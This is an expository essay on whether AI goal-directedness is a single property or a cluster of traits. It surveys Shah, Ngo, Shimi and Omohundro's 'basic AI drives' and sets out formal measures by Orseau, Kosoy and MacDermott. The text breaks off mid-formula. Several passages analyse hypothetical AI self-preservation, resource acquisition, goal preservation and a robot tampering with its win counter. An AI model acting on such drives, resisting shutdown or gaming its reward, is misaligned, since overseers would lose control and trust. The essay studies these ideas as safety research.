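# Defining agency: whether goal-directedness is one fundamental property or a cluster of traits

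## What is being asked, and the terms it uses

In artificial intelligence, an agent is roughly a system that acts to bring something about, and goal-directedness is the property of acting in that way. Arguments about the risks of advanced AI rely heavily on both ideas. One common argument is that a very capable system will pursue some goal, its designers will probably get that goal slightly wrong, and the best way to achieve a slightly wrong goal can be terrible by the standard of the right one. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed this as the Misspecified Goal argument in a 2018 post. Researchers disagree, though, about what makes a system an agent. Some expect to find one property that all agents share, while others think the word covers a loose cluster of traits that often, but not always, occur together.

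The disagreement matters to anyone who proposes to build a "less agentic" AI. Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, thought most safety researchers would favour building less agentic systems first and using them to help make later, more agentic ones safe. One way to make a system less agentic is quantilisation, in which it picks at random from among its better options instead of always taking the best. Another is to shorten the system's horizon. Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, describes a set of separate AI services, in which one part draws up plans over the span of an hour and another carries out the next step and leaves instructions. Steven Byrnes, commenting on that post, suggested a question-answering system that never works out the effects of its own answers.

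If agency is one quantity, these three proposals are different ways to reduce it, and an engineer with a good measurement could see by how much. If agency is several things, each proposal may reduce a different one, and a system could score as less agentic on one measure while keeping whatever made it dangerous. Ngo judged that work on less agentic AI had been "held back by a lack of clarity around these concepts".

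### Goals and utility functions

A thermostat, a chess engine and a person playing chess can each be said to have a goal. The thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off when it rises above that. The engine searches through possible continuations and plays the move that scores best. The person wants to win but has other goals too, and may resign early to have lunch. Most people would call the person an agent but hesitate to say the same of the engine. Few would call the thermostat an agent, although its "goal" is the easiest of the three to write down.

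Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defines goal-directed behavior as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". Many authors use "agency" to mean the same thing, but some also include traits such as individuality or autonomy.

The word "goal" is also ambiguous. Ngo separates a system's design objectives, meaning what its makers or evolution selected it to do well, from the goals the system itself has. Insects contribute to complex societies because evolution gave them the right instincts, and they don't need to understand what those instincts achieve. Similarly, a thermostat's manufacturer designed it to keep the room at 20 degrees, but that doesn't settle whether the thermostat itself has that goal.

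Decision theory offers a seemingly precise alternative, in which a goal-directed system could be defined as one whose behaviour maximises some utility function. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, or to each whole history of events, with higher numbers for the more preferred. A function for the thermostat might give 1 to every minute at 20 degrees and 0 to every other minute. One for the chess player would also have to cover outcomes outside the game, such as having lunch. When outcomes are uncertain, an action's expected utility is calculated by multiplying each possible outcome's number by its probability and adding the results.

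### The triviality problem

Shah explained in posts from 2018 and 2019 why that definition fails. Suppose the thermostat acts three times, and each time it can go on or off. The room is cold, cold, then warm, and the thermostat goes on, on, off. A utility function can assign 1 to each action that matches what the thermostat did at that step, and 0 to any other action. The sequence on, on, off scores 3, and each of the other seven possible sequences scores 2 or less, so the thermostat has maximised this function.

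Next take a thermostat with a loose wire, which goes on, off, on for reasons that have nothing to do with the room. A second function, which pays 1 for each of those actions and 0 otherwise, gives the broken thermostat its full 3 as well. Each of the eight sequences comes out best under some function. In general, for a system with any rule of behaviour whatever, one can set

U(h, a) = 1 if the system takes action *a* after history *h*, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

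The system collects the maximum at every step. (There is one wrinkle. Where an action can prolong the run, a system could sacrifice a point now to collect more later, so that what it actually did would no longer be the maximum. A function that pays nothing at all after the first departure removes the problem.)

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out the argument in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. The comment accepts the argument as technically sound, but its writer thinks it misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goals. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, replying to Shah, applied the first premise to inanimate objects. A screwdriver, in his example, maximises the transmission of whatever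 turning force someone applies to it, and a rock maximises holding its molecules together in accordance with the laws of physics.

Shah argued that intelligence alone does not make a system goal-directed, so the problem remains even if we set aside screwdrivers and loose wires and consider only intelligent systems. A system could model the world well enough to predict what each action would lead to, and still choose its actions by a rule that ignores those predictions, such as taking the one whose name comes first in the alphabet. Nobody would want to build such a system, but the mathematics of utility does not rule it out.

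The triviality problem does not show that advanced AI will lack goals. Shah himself thought it quite likely that a superintelligent system would have them by default, because goal-directed systems are economically useful. He objected that much writing on AI risk assumed goal-directedness, often without saying so, which made the assumption hard to notice, let alone question.

One can repair the definition by allowing fewer utility functions. If the functions can depend only on the room's temperature, and not on the clicks of the switch, then the broken thermostat does badly on any function that favours 20 degrees. Or one could allow only simple functions, which would exclude a function that amounts to a transcript of everything the system did. Either restriction gives the definition some content, but anyone who adds one then needs a reason to think that real AI systems will satisfy the restricted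 definition.

### Behaviour and structure

One problem with the utility function above is that it depends only on what the system actually did. Shah's post on the Misspecified Goal argument compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One reads the rules and uses the minimax method, which assumes that the opponent will always reply as well as possible and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other uses a lookup table that lists a move for every position. The two play identically until someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The minimax program still plays perfectly, while the table keeps producing the old moves and loses to almost anyone.

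Shah concludes from this that to call a system goal-directed is to say that one can predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation by working out what would best achieve its goal. One reader objected that a goal must have been involved in making the table. Shah agreed, but added that the goal used to choose the table need not be inside the program.

Definitions fall into two broad kinds. Behavioural definitions depend only on what a system does, or would do, in various circumstances, while structural definitions, which other authors call cognitive or mechanistic, depend on what happens inside it. Ngo cites a structural definition from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who count a system as an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A typical chess engine qualifies, but a thermostat does not,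 because it does not search. People are harder to classify, since it is unclear whether they meet the requirement of explicit representation. Ngo asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly, and Shah likewise observes that people pursue goals although no goal is "baked into the brain".

Behavioural definitions have difficulty identifying people's goals when people pursue them badly. A beginner who loses to a chess engine in twenty moves was trying to win, but the moves fit a wish to lose about as well. Ngo concludes that finding the goals of systems that do not take the best available actions requires examining how they think. A behavioural theorist could respond by considering a wider range of cases, such as what the beginner would do if someone pointed out a mate in one.

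*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* uses an analogy from computer science to show how a system can meet a behavioural definition of goal-directedness without meeting a mechanistic one. A finite automaton is an abstract machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads symbols. It is deterministic if each symbol leads to exactly one next state, and non-deterministic if a symbol may lead to several. A deterministic machine can emulate a non-deterministic one, and is then non-deterministic in its behaviour but deterministic in its mechanism. Similarly, a system might act just as a planner would without doing any planning internally.

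The separation has limits. Shimi's *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* points out that even a purely structural definition constrains behaviour, since a given structure allows some behaviour and rules out the rest. He adds that people ultimately care about behaviour because it is what does the harm.

### Why the danger argument seems to need goals

The best-known link between goals and danger is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. As Ngo states it, some intermediate goals would improve a system's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. These include staying in existence, acquiring resources, developing technology and self-improvement. A much-quoted line about a coffee-fetching robot illustrates the first: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The robot can act to preserve itself without a programmed survival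 instinct if it works out that being switched off would keep the coffee from arriving. The same reasoning applies to a system built to prove theorems or run a factory, so the thesis can cover future systems whose final goals nobody yet knows.

The reasoning works only for a system that chooses actions for their consequences. The thermostat with the loose wire maximises a utility function, as everything does, but it will not protect its power supply. If someone pulls the plug, its behaviour still maximises a function that assigns 1 to going dead at exactly that moment. Ngo adds two conditions. The final goal must be large enough in scale for extra resources to help, and the system must identify the useful means and pursue them even when they lead to extreme outcomes. An ordinary chess engine has a goal and chooses means to it, but its only options are moves on the board.

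Ngo is wary of treating people as proof that intelligent beings gather power as a means to other goals. People do save money and seek promotion, but evolution also gave them a direct drive towards power, so it is hard to tell how much of their ambition comes from reasoning about what power is good for.

Shah's post on the Misspecified Goal argument treats power-seeking as a consequence of having goals, not as what defines them. This distinction is useful because if a goal-directed system were defined as one that gathers power, the argument would be true by definition and would leave open whether any actual AI system was of that kind.

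Having a goal does not settle the matter alone either. In his exchange with Shah, Byrnes compared an AI whose goal is to make a racing car go as fast as possible with one whose goal is that its human overseer achieves her goals. Both have to observe and experiment to learn what works, and Byrnes could see no fundamental difference between them, except that the second did not seem to acquire the worrying intermediate goals. Shah broadly agreed. He had placed AI systems that learn their objective from a human between those that are clearly goal-directed and those that clearly are not, because their actions serve a goal that belongs to someone else. Ordinary intuition about the word "goal" gives little guidance about these systems, which people have serious reasons to build.

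### Three questions that are easily confused

Some of the disagreement about agency comes from running together three separate questions.

One question of method is where research should start. A researcher taking the forward approach defines goal-directedness from intuitions about it, then tests whether the risk arguments hold under that definition. A researcher taking the backward approach starts with the risk arguments, or with dangerous systems, and asks which traits they require.

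Another question is whether "goal-directedness" names a single property or several traits that can vary separately. This is different from asking whether goal-directedness comes in degrees, since a single quantity such as temperature can also come in degrees. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper, analyses goal-directedness along a continuum from simple dynamical systems through living organisms to current AI. Such a continuum is compatible with either a single underlying property or a summary score that combines several.

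The remaining question is whether goal-directedness belongs to the system or to our description of it. Someone who cannot follow a chess engine's code can best predict its behaviour by assuming it will try to win. Its programmer, with enough time, could compute each move without mentioning winning. In the post on the Misspecified Goal argument, Shah distinguished two things that "it pursues a goal" might mean. It might mean that the goal predicts the system's behaviour in new situations with high accuracy. Or it might mean only that the speaker knows too little to have a better model, in which case extending the model to extreme scenarios would be reckless. The 2026 paper leans towards the first reading, since it proposes tests that intervene in a system to distinguish mechanisms that store a goal from the mere appearance of one. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the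 Eye of the Beholder*, examine both behavioural and mechanistic methods of detecting goals and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A researcher could start from the dangers and discover that a single property lies behind them all. One could also hold that agency is a cluster of traits, each as objective as mass. And if goal-directedness does depend on the observer, it may still do so in only one way.

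### The order of events

Shah published the first of his four posts in 2018 and the last on 7 January 2019. Ngo published his essay on goals and agency, which lists six traits, on 29 September 2020. In 2021 Adam Shimi, with Michele Campolo and Joe Collman, published a review of the literature on goal-directedness. Daniel Kokotajlo argued for the backward approach in a comment on the review, and Shimi replied with a post defending the forward approach. Kokotajlo and Ngo both commented on that post, and Ngo wrote that agency has no formal core. The dispute over utility functions continued during this period, and Grace published her reply to Shah on 25 March 2021.

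## Defining goal-directedness first and testing the danger arguments afterwards

Adam Shimi took up goal-directedness after reading Shah's four posts. He wanted to understand Shah's arguments and find out whether alternatives to goal-directed AI were possible. At first he expected to work forward from intuitions about goals and backward from the arguments about danger until the two met, but he gradually lost interest in working backward. When Kokotajlo recommended working backward in his comment on the literature review, Shimi wrote his 2021 post to explain why he had stopped.

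In his order of work, a researcher writes down a definition, checks it against intuitions about goals, and then asks whether the risk arguments hold for systems that meet it. The definition "maximises some utility function" fails the check against intuitions because it includes the thermostat with the loose wire, so nobody needs to test the risk arguments against it. A definition such as "searches through plans for the one that best serves an explicit objective" passes that check, and the researcher can then ask whether such a system would resist being switched off.

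There is a good case for this order. If a researcher picks a definition because it makes the risk argument work, the argument's success is unsurprising, and she still has to show that real systems fit the definition. Settling on the definition first keeps her from tailoring it to the conclusion. The order also suits Shimi's original practical question. He guessed that the risk arguments do work for a definition close to ordinary intuitions, but he was much less sure what a less goal-directed system would look like and whether it could compete with a goal-directed one. An argument about dangerous systems helps little with that, since it covers only the highly goal-directed end of the scale.

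Shimi and his co-authors borrowed a comparison from Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, who likened intuitions in philosophy to experimental data in science. On this view, a theory should mostly agree with intuitions in the simple and obvious cases. It may contradict one of them, but only if it is solidly grounded in most of the others.

### The argument against working backward

Shimi's main reason for abandoning the backward approach came from trying it on Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain "drives", meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The paper is an early source for the idea that Bostrom later called instrumental convergence.

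Shimi found that the argument for self-improvement uses only the idea that a goal-directed system will do things that clearly improve its ability to reach its goal. He found that the argument for rationality likewise relies on goal-directed systems trying to get better at accomplishing their goals. He thought the same was true of the paper's other drives and, as far as he knew, of every AI risk argument that uses the notion. So a researcher who studies these arguments to define goal-directedness learns only that a goal-directed system tries to get better at reaching its goals, which is circular because it relies on the notion she wanted to define.

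Omohundro's own definitions partly support this. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the approved transcript of a ten-minute lecture on the paper, defines an intelligent system as one "attempting to accomplish some goal" by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. That definition doesn't settle whether a thermostat has a goal. An earlier lecture, published by his company Self-Aware Systems (2007), comes closer to describing a mechanism. It says that a goal-driven system has goals, considers different actions, and takes an action if it tends to lead to the goals more than the others would. This definition excludes a thermostat, which doesn't consider alternatives.

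### Whether the circle holds for every drive

Shimi discussed two drives and generalised to the rest. Omohundro's talk gives a reason for each drive, so readers can check whether the reasons depend on anything besides the notion of a goal-directed system.

Omohundro's argument for self-improvement assumes a long future as well as goal-directedness. He argues that a system which makes its algorithms more efficient "is going to have better performance forever", but the system needs enough time to benefit from the improvement. Suppose a system proves 10 theorems an hour, and could spend 5 hours rewriting itself to prove 12 an hour. Over *H* hours it proves 10*H* theorems if it leaves its code alone and 12(*H* − 5) if it rewrites itself, so it proves more by rewriting only when *H* is greater than 30. A system that aims to prove as many theorems as it can by this time tomorrow should therefore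 leave its code alone. It is as goal-directed as a system with a year to work, but it has a shorter horizon, which an engineer could choose separately from how goal-directed the system is.

Omohundro also assumed that the system can model the future effects of its actions, including changes to itself. He noted that a change that subtly altered its goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence, so he thought it would study itself carefully before making changes. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, considers similar systems, which are agentic and can follow complex courses of action to maximise an objective function, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Salib's title reads as an ordinary claim that might be true or false, whereas it would be a contradiction in terms if the drive to self-improve were part of what "goal-directed" means.

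Shimi's diagnosis fits the rationality drive best. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She can travel in circles, spending time and energy on each leg, and never end up better off by her own standards. Competitors have a reason to find and exploit such inconsistencies. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to remove even those that nobody was yet exploiting, if this did not take too many resources, because it would then do better by its own values. But even here, the argument works only if the preferences are about which city she is in. Someone who enjoys the travelling has lost nothing, so the argument also needs a restriction on what counts as a goal.

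Whether a system tries to preserve its goals depends partly on what those goals are. Omohundro reasoned that the best way to maximise your utility is to keep maximising that utility and not some other. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) applies this to a chess robot, which would resist anyone who tried to add checkers to its goals, because it would then play less chess. But Omohundro's talk allows three exceptions, in which a system still chooses its actions for the sake of goals but might change those goals. It might have an unusual utility function that rewards it for changing the function stored inside it. It might delete parts of a very large function to save storage, if it expected never to use them. Or it might add a desire for revenge even to its own detriment, and show its rivals the change to deter them. The 2013 text adds a fourth exception, in which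 a very poor system accepts payment for altering its goals to promote a marketer's products.

Omohundro's chess robot also has a register that counts its wins. A robot whose goal is to maximize that number can increase it directly instead of playing chess, while a robot whose goal is to win actual games achieves nothing by changing the register. The two robots could be equally capable and single-minded, and could behave identically until they gained access to their own memory.

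The argument for self-protection is the shortest. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argued that a robot with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay on because it can't play when it is off. This requires the robot to know that being off would stop it from playing. A chess engine that models only the board has no representation of a power switch, however well it plays. The argument also depends on the exact goal, since a robot that aims for good chess to be played, by any player, might accept replacement by a stronger one.

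Omohundro claimed in the talk that more space, time, energy and matter help with almost all goals, and that the system has no prior concern about whom it hurts in getting them. The first claim is a generalisation that allows exceptions, and the second assumes that the system's goals leave out concern for others. Neither follows from a system having goals. The assumed lack of concern accounts for much of the danger, since plenty of people acquire resources without harming anyone.

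The circularity is therefore real but more limited than Shimi thought. In each argument, the system adopts some means because it serves the goal, and Omohundro does not explain what this involves. But the arguments also require the system to have a long horizon, a model of itself as a thing in the world, and goals with a certain content. A researcher can find these requirements by working backward, though readers can easily miss them. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical blog post, reads Omohundro as claiming that existing AIs are already "goal seeking systems" and that for such systems the goals will always justify the means, but Omohundro's talk is about what systems will do "once they get sufficiently powerful".

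*AI prediction case study 5* treats humans as possible counterexamples to the thesis. If an AI could have any motivation a human has, then the thesis should apply to humans too. Yet humans are not expected utility maximisers (financial traders at work may come closest), and they seldom try to become more rational, with some deliberately avoiding it. The case study concludes that the claim about AIs in general needs more assumptions. One could reply that humans are not goal-directed enough, but that reply would need a measure of goal-directedness, and it would be hard to reconcile with a method that draws its intuitions about goals largely from humans.

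### Five tests for a definition

The intuitions for Shimi's middle step come from the literature review, in which he, Campolo and Collman drew five tests for any proposed definition from work in AI safety, philosophy and psychology. They wanted anyone who proposed a definition to address the intuitions behind the tests, though they did not claim that all of those intuitions were correct. The tests apply to definitions, but each one also suggests which systems a good definition should rank high or low.

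Shah's triviality problem supplies one test: a definition must not let every utility function count as a goal. It should exclude systems like the thermostat with the loose wire. Shah thought that human well-being should count as a goal and that picking actions by their first letter should not, but he admitted that he did not know how to draw the line in theory. The reviewers described several attempts. One, from a writer called Hoagy, admits only classes of utility functions for which the system's available actions systematically change how much utility it can expect. Ngo described goals in terms of the system's own concepts instead of utility functions. These concepts may refer to outcomes, rules or the system's own thoughts. The reviewers noted that the problem of finding such concepts inside a system was far from solved.

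The test of explainability comes mainly from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed treating a system as a rational holder of beliefs and desires whenever that improves our predictions. The physicist Max Tegmark has a similar idea, which he illustrates with a football match. Newton's laws are the simplest explanation of the ball's flight, but the player's run is easier to explain by her wish to score. Under this test, the more goal-directed a system is, the more useful it should be to explain it by its goals rather than mechanically. AlphaGo, the Go program, does well, since anyone can predict that it will win without being able to predict its next move. ELIZA, an early chatbot that picked out keywords and turned the user's remarks into questions, should do badly, because a few simple rules explain it completely. Its users still became attached to it, so people's readiness to explain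 a system psychologically is a poor guide to whether that explanation predicts anything.

Commenting on a draft, Shah thought this was a reasonable account of what people mean by goals but doubted that the resulting definition could reveal much about AI risk. The reviewers answered that human intuitions are better calibrated for systems that are easy to explain in terms of goals, so risk scenarios about such systems deserve more credence. This is a modest defence, since it leaves open whether those systems are any more dangerous.

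Generalisation has the widest support. Psychologists and neuroscientists have contrasted goal-directed behaviour with habit for more than 50 years. Habit is automatic and takes little effort, but it is inflexible. Goal-directed behaviour takes deliberation and adapts when circumstances change. A commuter who drives to the old office a week after the firm has moved is acting from habit. Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* makes adaptation central. When someone reverses the rules of tic-tac-toe, its minimax program adapts but its lookup table doesn't. The reviewers found nobody who denied that goal-directed systems generalise, at least assuming some competence. A system can generalise without pursuing the goal its designers intended, as with the trained system that Hubinger and colleagues worried about, which adapts skilfully in pursuit of an unintended goal.

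Far-sightedness is different, because it comes almost entirely from AI safety writing. Ngo lists sensitivity to large scales among his traits, and Shah's examples of systems without goals include one that cares only about its supervisor's short-term preferences. Outside the field, neither Dennett nor the neuroscientists require a long view. By their criteria, a squirrel that goes straight for a nut is goal-directed, but it scores low on far-sightedness. The reviewers suggested that the intuition behind this trait probably stems from safety concerns, including Omohundro's. If so, the danger arguments have already influenced the definition that was supposed to come before them, and agreement between this test and those arguments doesn't independently support either.

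The last test is competence, which the reviewers split into two parts. The first is how far a system can get towards its goal, and goal-directedness should require only a little of this. A weak chess player wants to win as much as a strong one. Dennett would attribute the difference in their play to the weak player's beliefs about the game, and Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed that a program can sometimes infer goals from the behaviour of planners with limited rationality. Someone who moves pieces at random falls below the minimum. The second part is efficiency, or how fast the system approaches its goal, which should rise with goal-directedness. The reviewers raised a difficulty with the quantiliser, which chooses randomly among good options and is meant to accomplish its task while avoiding the side effects of extreme optimisation. If it succeeds, it is less efficient but about as able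 to reach its goal, and it is hard to say whether it is also less goal-directed.

Shimi and his co-authors left self-awareness off the list. Ngo had included it among his traits, but they found no other source that made it a condition of goal-directedness, and so they judged it too far from a consensus. By the standard of collecting shared intuitions that was reasonable. But self-protection and self-improvement both depend on a system's having some model of itself. A definition could pass all five tests, cover a superb planner that has no idea it runs on a computer, and so include systems to which two of Omohundro's best-known arguments do not apply. (The review went on to score four existing proposals on the tests, and favoured Kosoy's formal measure and a version of Dennett's idea stated in terms of utility.)

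### The bet on the cluster of intuitions

Kokotajlo had suggested that if no definition makes the risk arguments work, then the arguments are wrong. Shimi accepted this in principle but said that directly proving that no suitable property exists "looks extremely hard". There are indefinitely many candidate properties, and ruling out some of them does not rule out the others.

People seem to use "goal-directedness" for a cluster of similar concepts, so Shimi proposed that researchers first try to formalise the cluster in a way that satisfies most of them, then test the risk arguments under that definition. If the arguments work, the problem is solved. If they fail, he would take that as strong evidence that they fail in general. He called this a bet that results under definitions within the cluster are representative of results under any definition of goal-directedness. He added that Shah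 seemed less convinced, for example about the importance of explainability.

The bet matters only if the arguments fail. If they hold under one definition, that is enough to show that a suitable property exists, whatever happens under the others, although someone must still show that real AI systems will have it. Failure under one definition is evidence about the others only to the extent that they share the features the arguments rely on. Omohundro's drives give some reason to doubt that they do. Two definitions could agree on all five tests while only one requires the system to represent itself, and the argument for self-protection may hold under that one and fail under the other. Shimi allowed for something similar when he wrote that a concept unconnected with goal-directedness might turn out to link the risk arguments, but he thought the present cluster was the best lead available.

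### Halpern's work as a model

When asked to defend the idea of a core concept, Shimi pointed to Joseph Halpern, a Cornell computer scientist who has written books on knowledge and on causation. Shimi quoted an interview in which the philosopher Livengood describes Halpern's method. Halpern goes through the puzzles philosophers have collected and formalises a core idea. He then says that to use the idea he must know the problem domain, which may add constraints and force him to adjust the idea until it looks odd by the standards of ordinary language.

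For example, he defines knowledge in computer networks so that a machine knows a fact if the fact holds in every state of the whole network that is compatible with the machine's own internal state. Suppose machine A sends a message over an unreliable line and B receives it. B then knows that the message arrived, but A does not until it receives an acknowledgement, because until then A's internal state is also compatible with a lost message. The definition keeps the familiar idea that someone who knows something can rule out the alternatives. It also implies, oddly, that a machine knows every logical consequence of what it knows, including consequences it could never compute, but this is often acceptable for designing network protocols.

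Shimi thought goal-directedness probably has a core of this kind that researchers can adapt for different uses. AI safety researchers need only the version that fits their problem. He granted that they could look for that version from the start, but expected it to be more efficient to find the core first and then adapt it.

The comparison shows that his method can work and that a formal concept can be useful even when it departs from ordinary speech, but it cannot show that goal-directedness has a core to find. Livengood also stresses that researchers need a problem in view to know what would make an answer right or wrong. This gives some support to Kokotajlo's complaint that the review judged definitions by what people had said about goals when it should have judged them by the risk arguments.

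### Intuitions drawn from people

Kokotajlo and Ngo both worried about where the intuitions come from. Ngo argued that a researcher who relies only on intuitions about human goals will probably miss important ideas, and that one who consults intuitions about extreme cases, such as superintelligences, is already doing something close to working backward. Kokotajlo also worried that a definition might serve the risk arguments well and still fail the check against intuition. For example, an AI company made up of thousands of narrow programs, none with anything like a human desire, might as a whole acquire resources and resist closure. If people would not intuitively call the company an agent, a researcher following the three-step order would discard the definition that covers it.

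Shimi replied that the intuitions are meant to capture the core idea, which is close to human goal-directedness, and that fitting it to AI comes afterwards. He told Kokotajlo that he did not share all the intuitions in the review, and that a definition that drops some of them but works for the risk arguments is "totally fine". He still wanted to keep the intuitions in mind because he thought most of them pointed in the right direction.

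A commenter on an earlier post had made the opposite complaint, arguing that human goals are the main reason to study goal-directedness. Alignment aims to build AI that does what humans want, the commenter reasoned, and that presupposes a sense in which humans want things. Shimi agreed that a finished theory should cover humans, but he thought studying simpler systems would yield insights that the complexity of humans hides.

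Kokotajlo suggested that intuitions should guide the search for a definition but not be a test it has to pass, and Shimi replied that the two of them seemed to agree. This was a considerable concession, because a definition that fails the middle step can then still go on to the last one, and the three-step order becomes advice about where to look first. Shimi later also withdrew his objection to working backward, in *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*.

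## Four formal definitions and what each one measures

If goal-directedness has the kind of core that Shimi expected, someone should be able to define it formally. A proposal by Vanessa Kosoy and three papers with authors at the AI company DeepMind are among the best attempts so far. All four describe a system by its policy, the rule that sets the probability of each action after any given history. All four also have to avoid the triviality problem, because every policy is optimal for some utility function.

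### Comparing a goal with a mechanical rule

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned Dennett's idea into a comparison between two kinds of explanation. A device explanation is a rule that maps the system's inputs directly to its actions, such as "if the room is cold, switch on". In an agent explanation, the system has a goal and usually takes one of the best available actions for reaching it, with some rate of error.

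Suppose an observer sees a system produce outputs *y* in response to inputs *x*. Let M_d(y | x) be the probability of those outputs averaged over all the device explanations the observer considers, and M_g(y | x) the same average over the agent explanations. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x)).

A system is therefore probably an agent if goals make its behaviour less surprising than mechanical rules do.

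Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and what is in the cell ahead (a wall, nothing, or one of the four balloons). That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion different deterministic devices. An agent has only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

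When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured "agent" by more than 900 to 1. The blue balloon was hard to reach by accident, so the calculation also favoured "agent" when the triangle took 66 steps to reach it, although 36 would have been enough. It favoured "device" when the triangle turned at each wall it met, even though an onlooker might say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls. In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned back for a different one. This looked like a device's behaviour until the experimenters allowed agents to change goals occasionally, after which the calculation strongly favoured "agent".

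The triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps shows how such verdicts are reached. One can score an explanation by its surprise, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the moves, so a lower score is better. The device explanations scored 18.0, and the agent explanations, which supposed that the triangle wanted a balloon, scored 37.5. Guessing each move at random would have scored 25 × ln 4, or 34.7, so the agent explanations predicted the moves worse than random guessing.

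When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the calculation gave a 92% probability that it was a device. But both explanations did worse than blind guessing, which would have scored 138.6 (lower is better). Devices scored 141.6 and agents 144.1. The 92% means only that the device explanation did better than the agent one, because the formula divides all the probability between those two options.

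The triviality problem doesn't arise in this toy world, because none of the four goals rewards a particular sequence of moves. For the general case, Orseau and colleagues propose weighting each explanation by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, so that every extra bit halves its weight. A utility function that spells out a long behaviour move by move is about as long as a direct description of that behaviour, so it gets no real advantage in weight.

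That remedy creates another problem. "Do whatever best serves this goal" is also a rule from inputs to outputs, so a sufficiently general language for devices can express any agent by adding a fixed length to the description. The agent explanation can therefore never be shorter than the device explanation by more than that fixed amount. One response is to penalize devices for the time they take to compute. But the scheme doesn't penalize agents for planning, so everything may then start to look like an agent, and the paper suggests counting the length of a goal twice to compensate. The line between agents and devices thus depends on penalties that the observer chooses. The paper accepts this and describes its definition as relative.

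### How much work the goal requires

Kosoy's measure, which Shimi and his co-authors favoured in their review, compares a policy with its rivals. It uses a utility function U, a prior ζ (beliefs about which environment the system is in) and a measure C of complexity in bits. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is some U and some ζ for which every policy π′ satisfies the following:

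if E[U | π′, ζ] ≥ E[U | π, ζ], then C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(U) + g.

E[U | π, ζ] is the utility someone with the prior ζ would expect from following π. D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ), which is never negative, measures how far ζ departs from a standard prior ζ₀ that favours simple environments. In words, any policy that does as well as π must be at least g bits more complex than the goal and the prior together. If a goal takes 200 bits and a prior 100, and no policy simpler than 5,000 bits does as well as π, then π scores at least 4,700.

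Now replace that goal with a function U_π that merely pays for the actions π takes. Anyone who has a program for U_π can turn it into a program for π by adding one instruction, "take whichever action U_π pays for". If the instruction costs c bits, then

C(π) ≤ C(U_π) + c.

The policy π obviously does as well as itself, so the definition applies to it too and requires

C(π) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(U_π) + g.

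Together these give g ≤ c − D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) ≤ c, so with the copied utility function, even a long, intricate policy has a g no greater than the few bits of the added instruction. Kosoy meant the D term to stop the same trick from working through the prior, where a system might "believe" that any departure from π leads to disaster.

A genuine goal can score higher only if good behaviour is more complex than the goal it serves. Program length alone makes this hard to achieve, for the reason that troubled Orseau and colleagues: "the best policy for U and ζ" is a short description of a policy that may be very hard to carry out. Kosoy therefore also charged for the time and memory that a policy uses, both when it runs and beforehand, as in training. It can take far more computation to find a winning move than to recognise a won game, and a policy gets credit for that difference. (She later noticed that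 a version without these charges also makes sense, because the standard prior covers every computable environment and no program can compute it exactly. In that version only an uncomputable policy could be perfectly goal-directed.)

Kosoy's measure requires the most competence of the four. A chess beginner may badly want to win, but a very simple policy would do as well against most opponents, so the beginner's g for the goal of winning is near zero. That fits poorly with the intuition in the review that a goal-directed system needs only a little ability. The measure is also impractical, since no program can compute the length of the shortest program for every task. Kosoy listed the amount of computation needed to evaluate g as an open problem.

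### A mouse and two doors

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also take up Dennett's idea, but they compare the goal-based prediction with blind guessing. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

The calculation starts with a causal model, which records which variables in a situation affect which others. The researcher picks out the variables to treat as decisions and a utility function U that depends on other variables. Then she builds a family of predictions, one for each level of success that the system could have at U, from the worst possible to the best. Each prediction is the most random policy that reaches its level of success, so it assumes nothing about the system beyond the goal and the degree of competence. The score is the advantage that the best of these predictions has over guessing:

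MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | what D depends on) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

Here π* ranges over the family of predictions, D ranges over the decisions, and n_D is the number of options at decision D. The expectation E_π averages over what the system actually does.

Suppose a mouse faces two doors, with cheese behind one of them. The cheese is equally likely to be behind either, the mouse can smell which, and U is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. With a single decision, every prediction in the family makes the probability of a door proportional to e^(βu), where u is the utility behind that door and β can be any number. The predicted chance of choosing the cheese is then

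q = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)),

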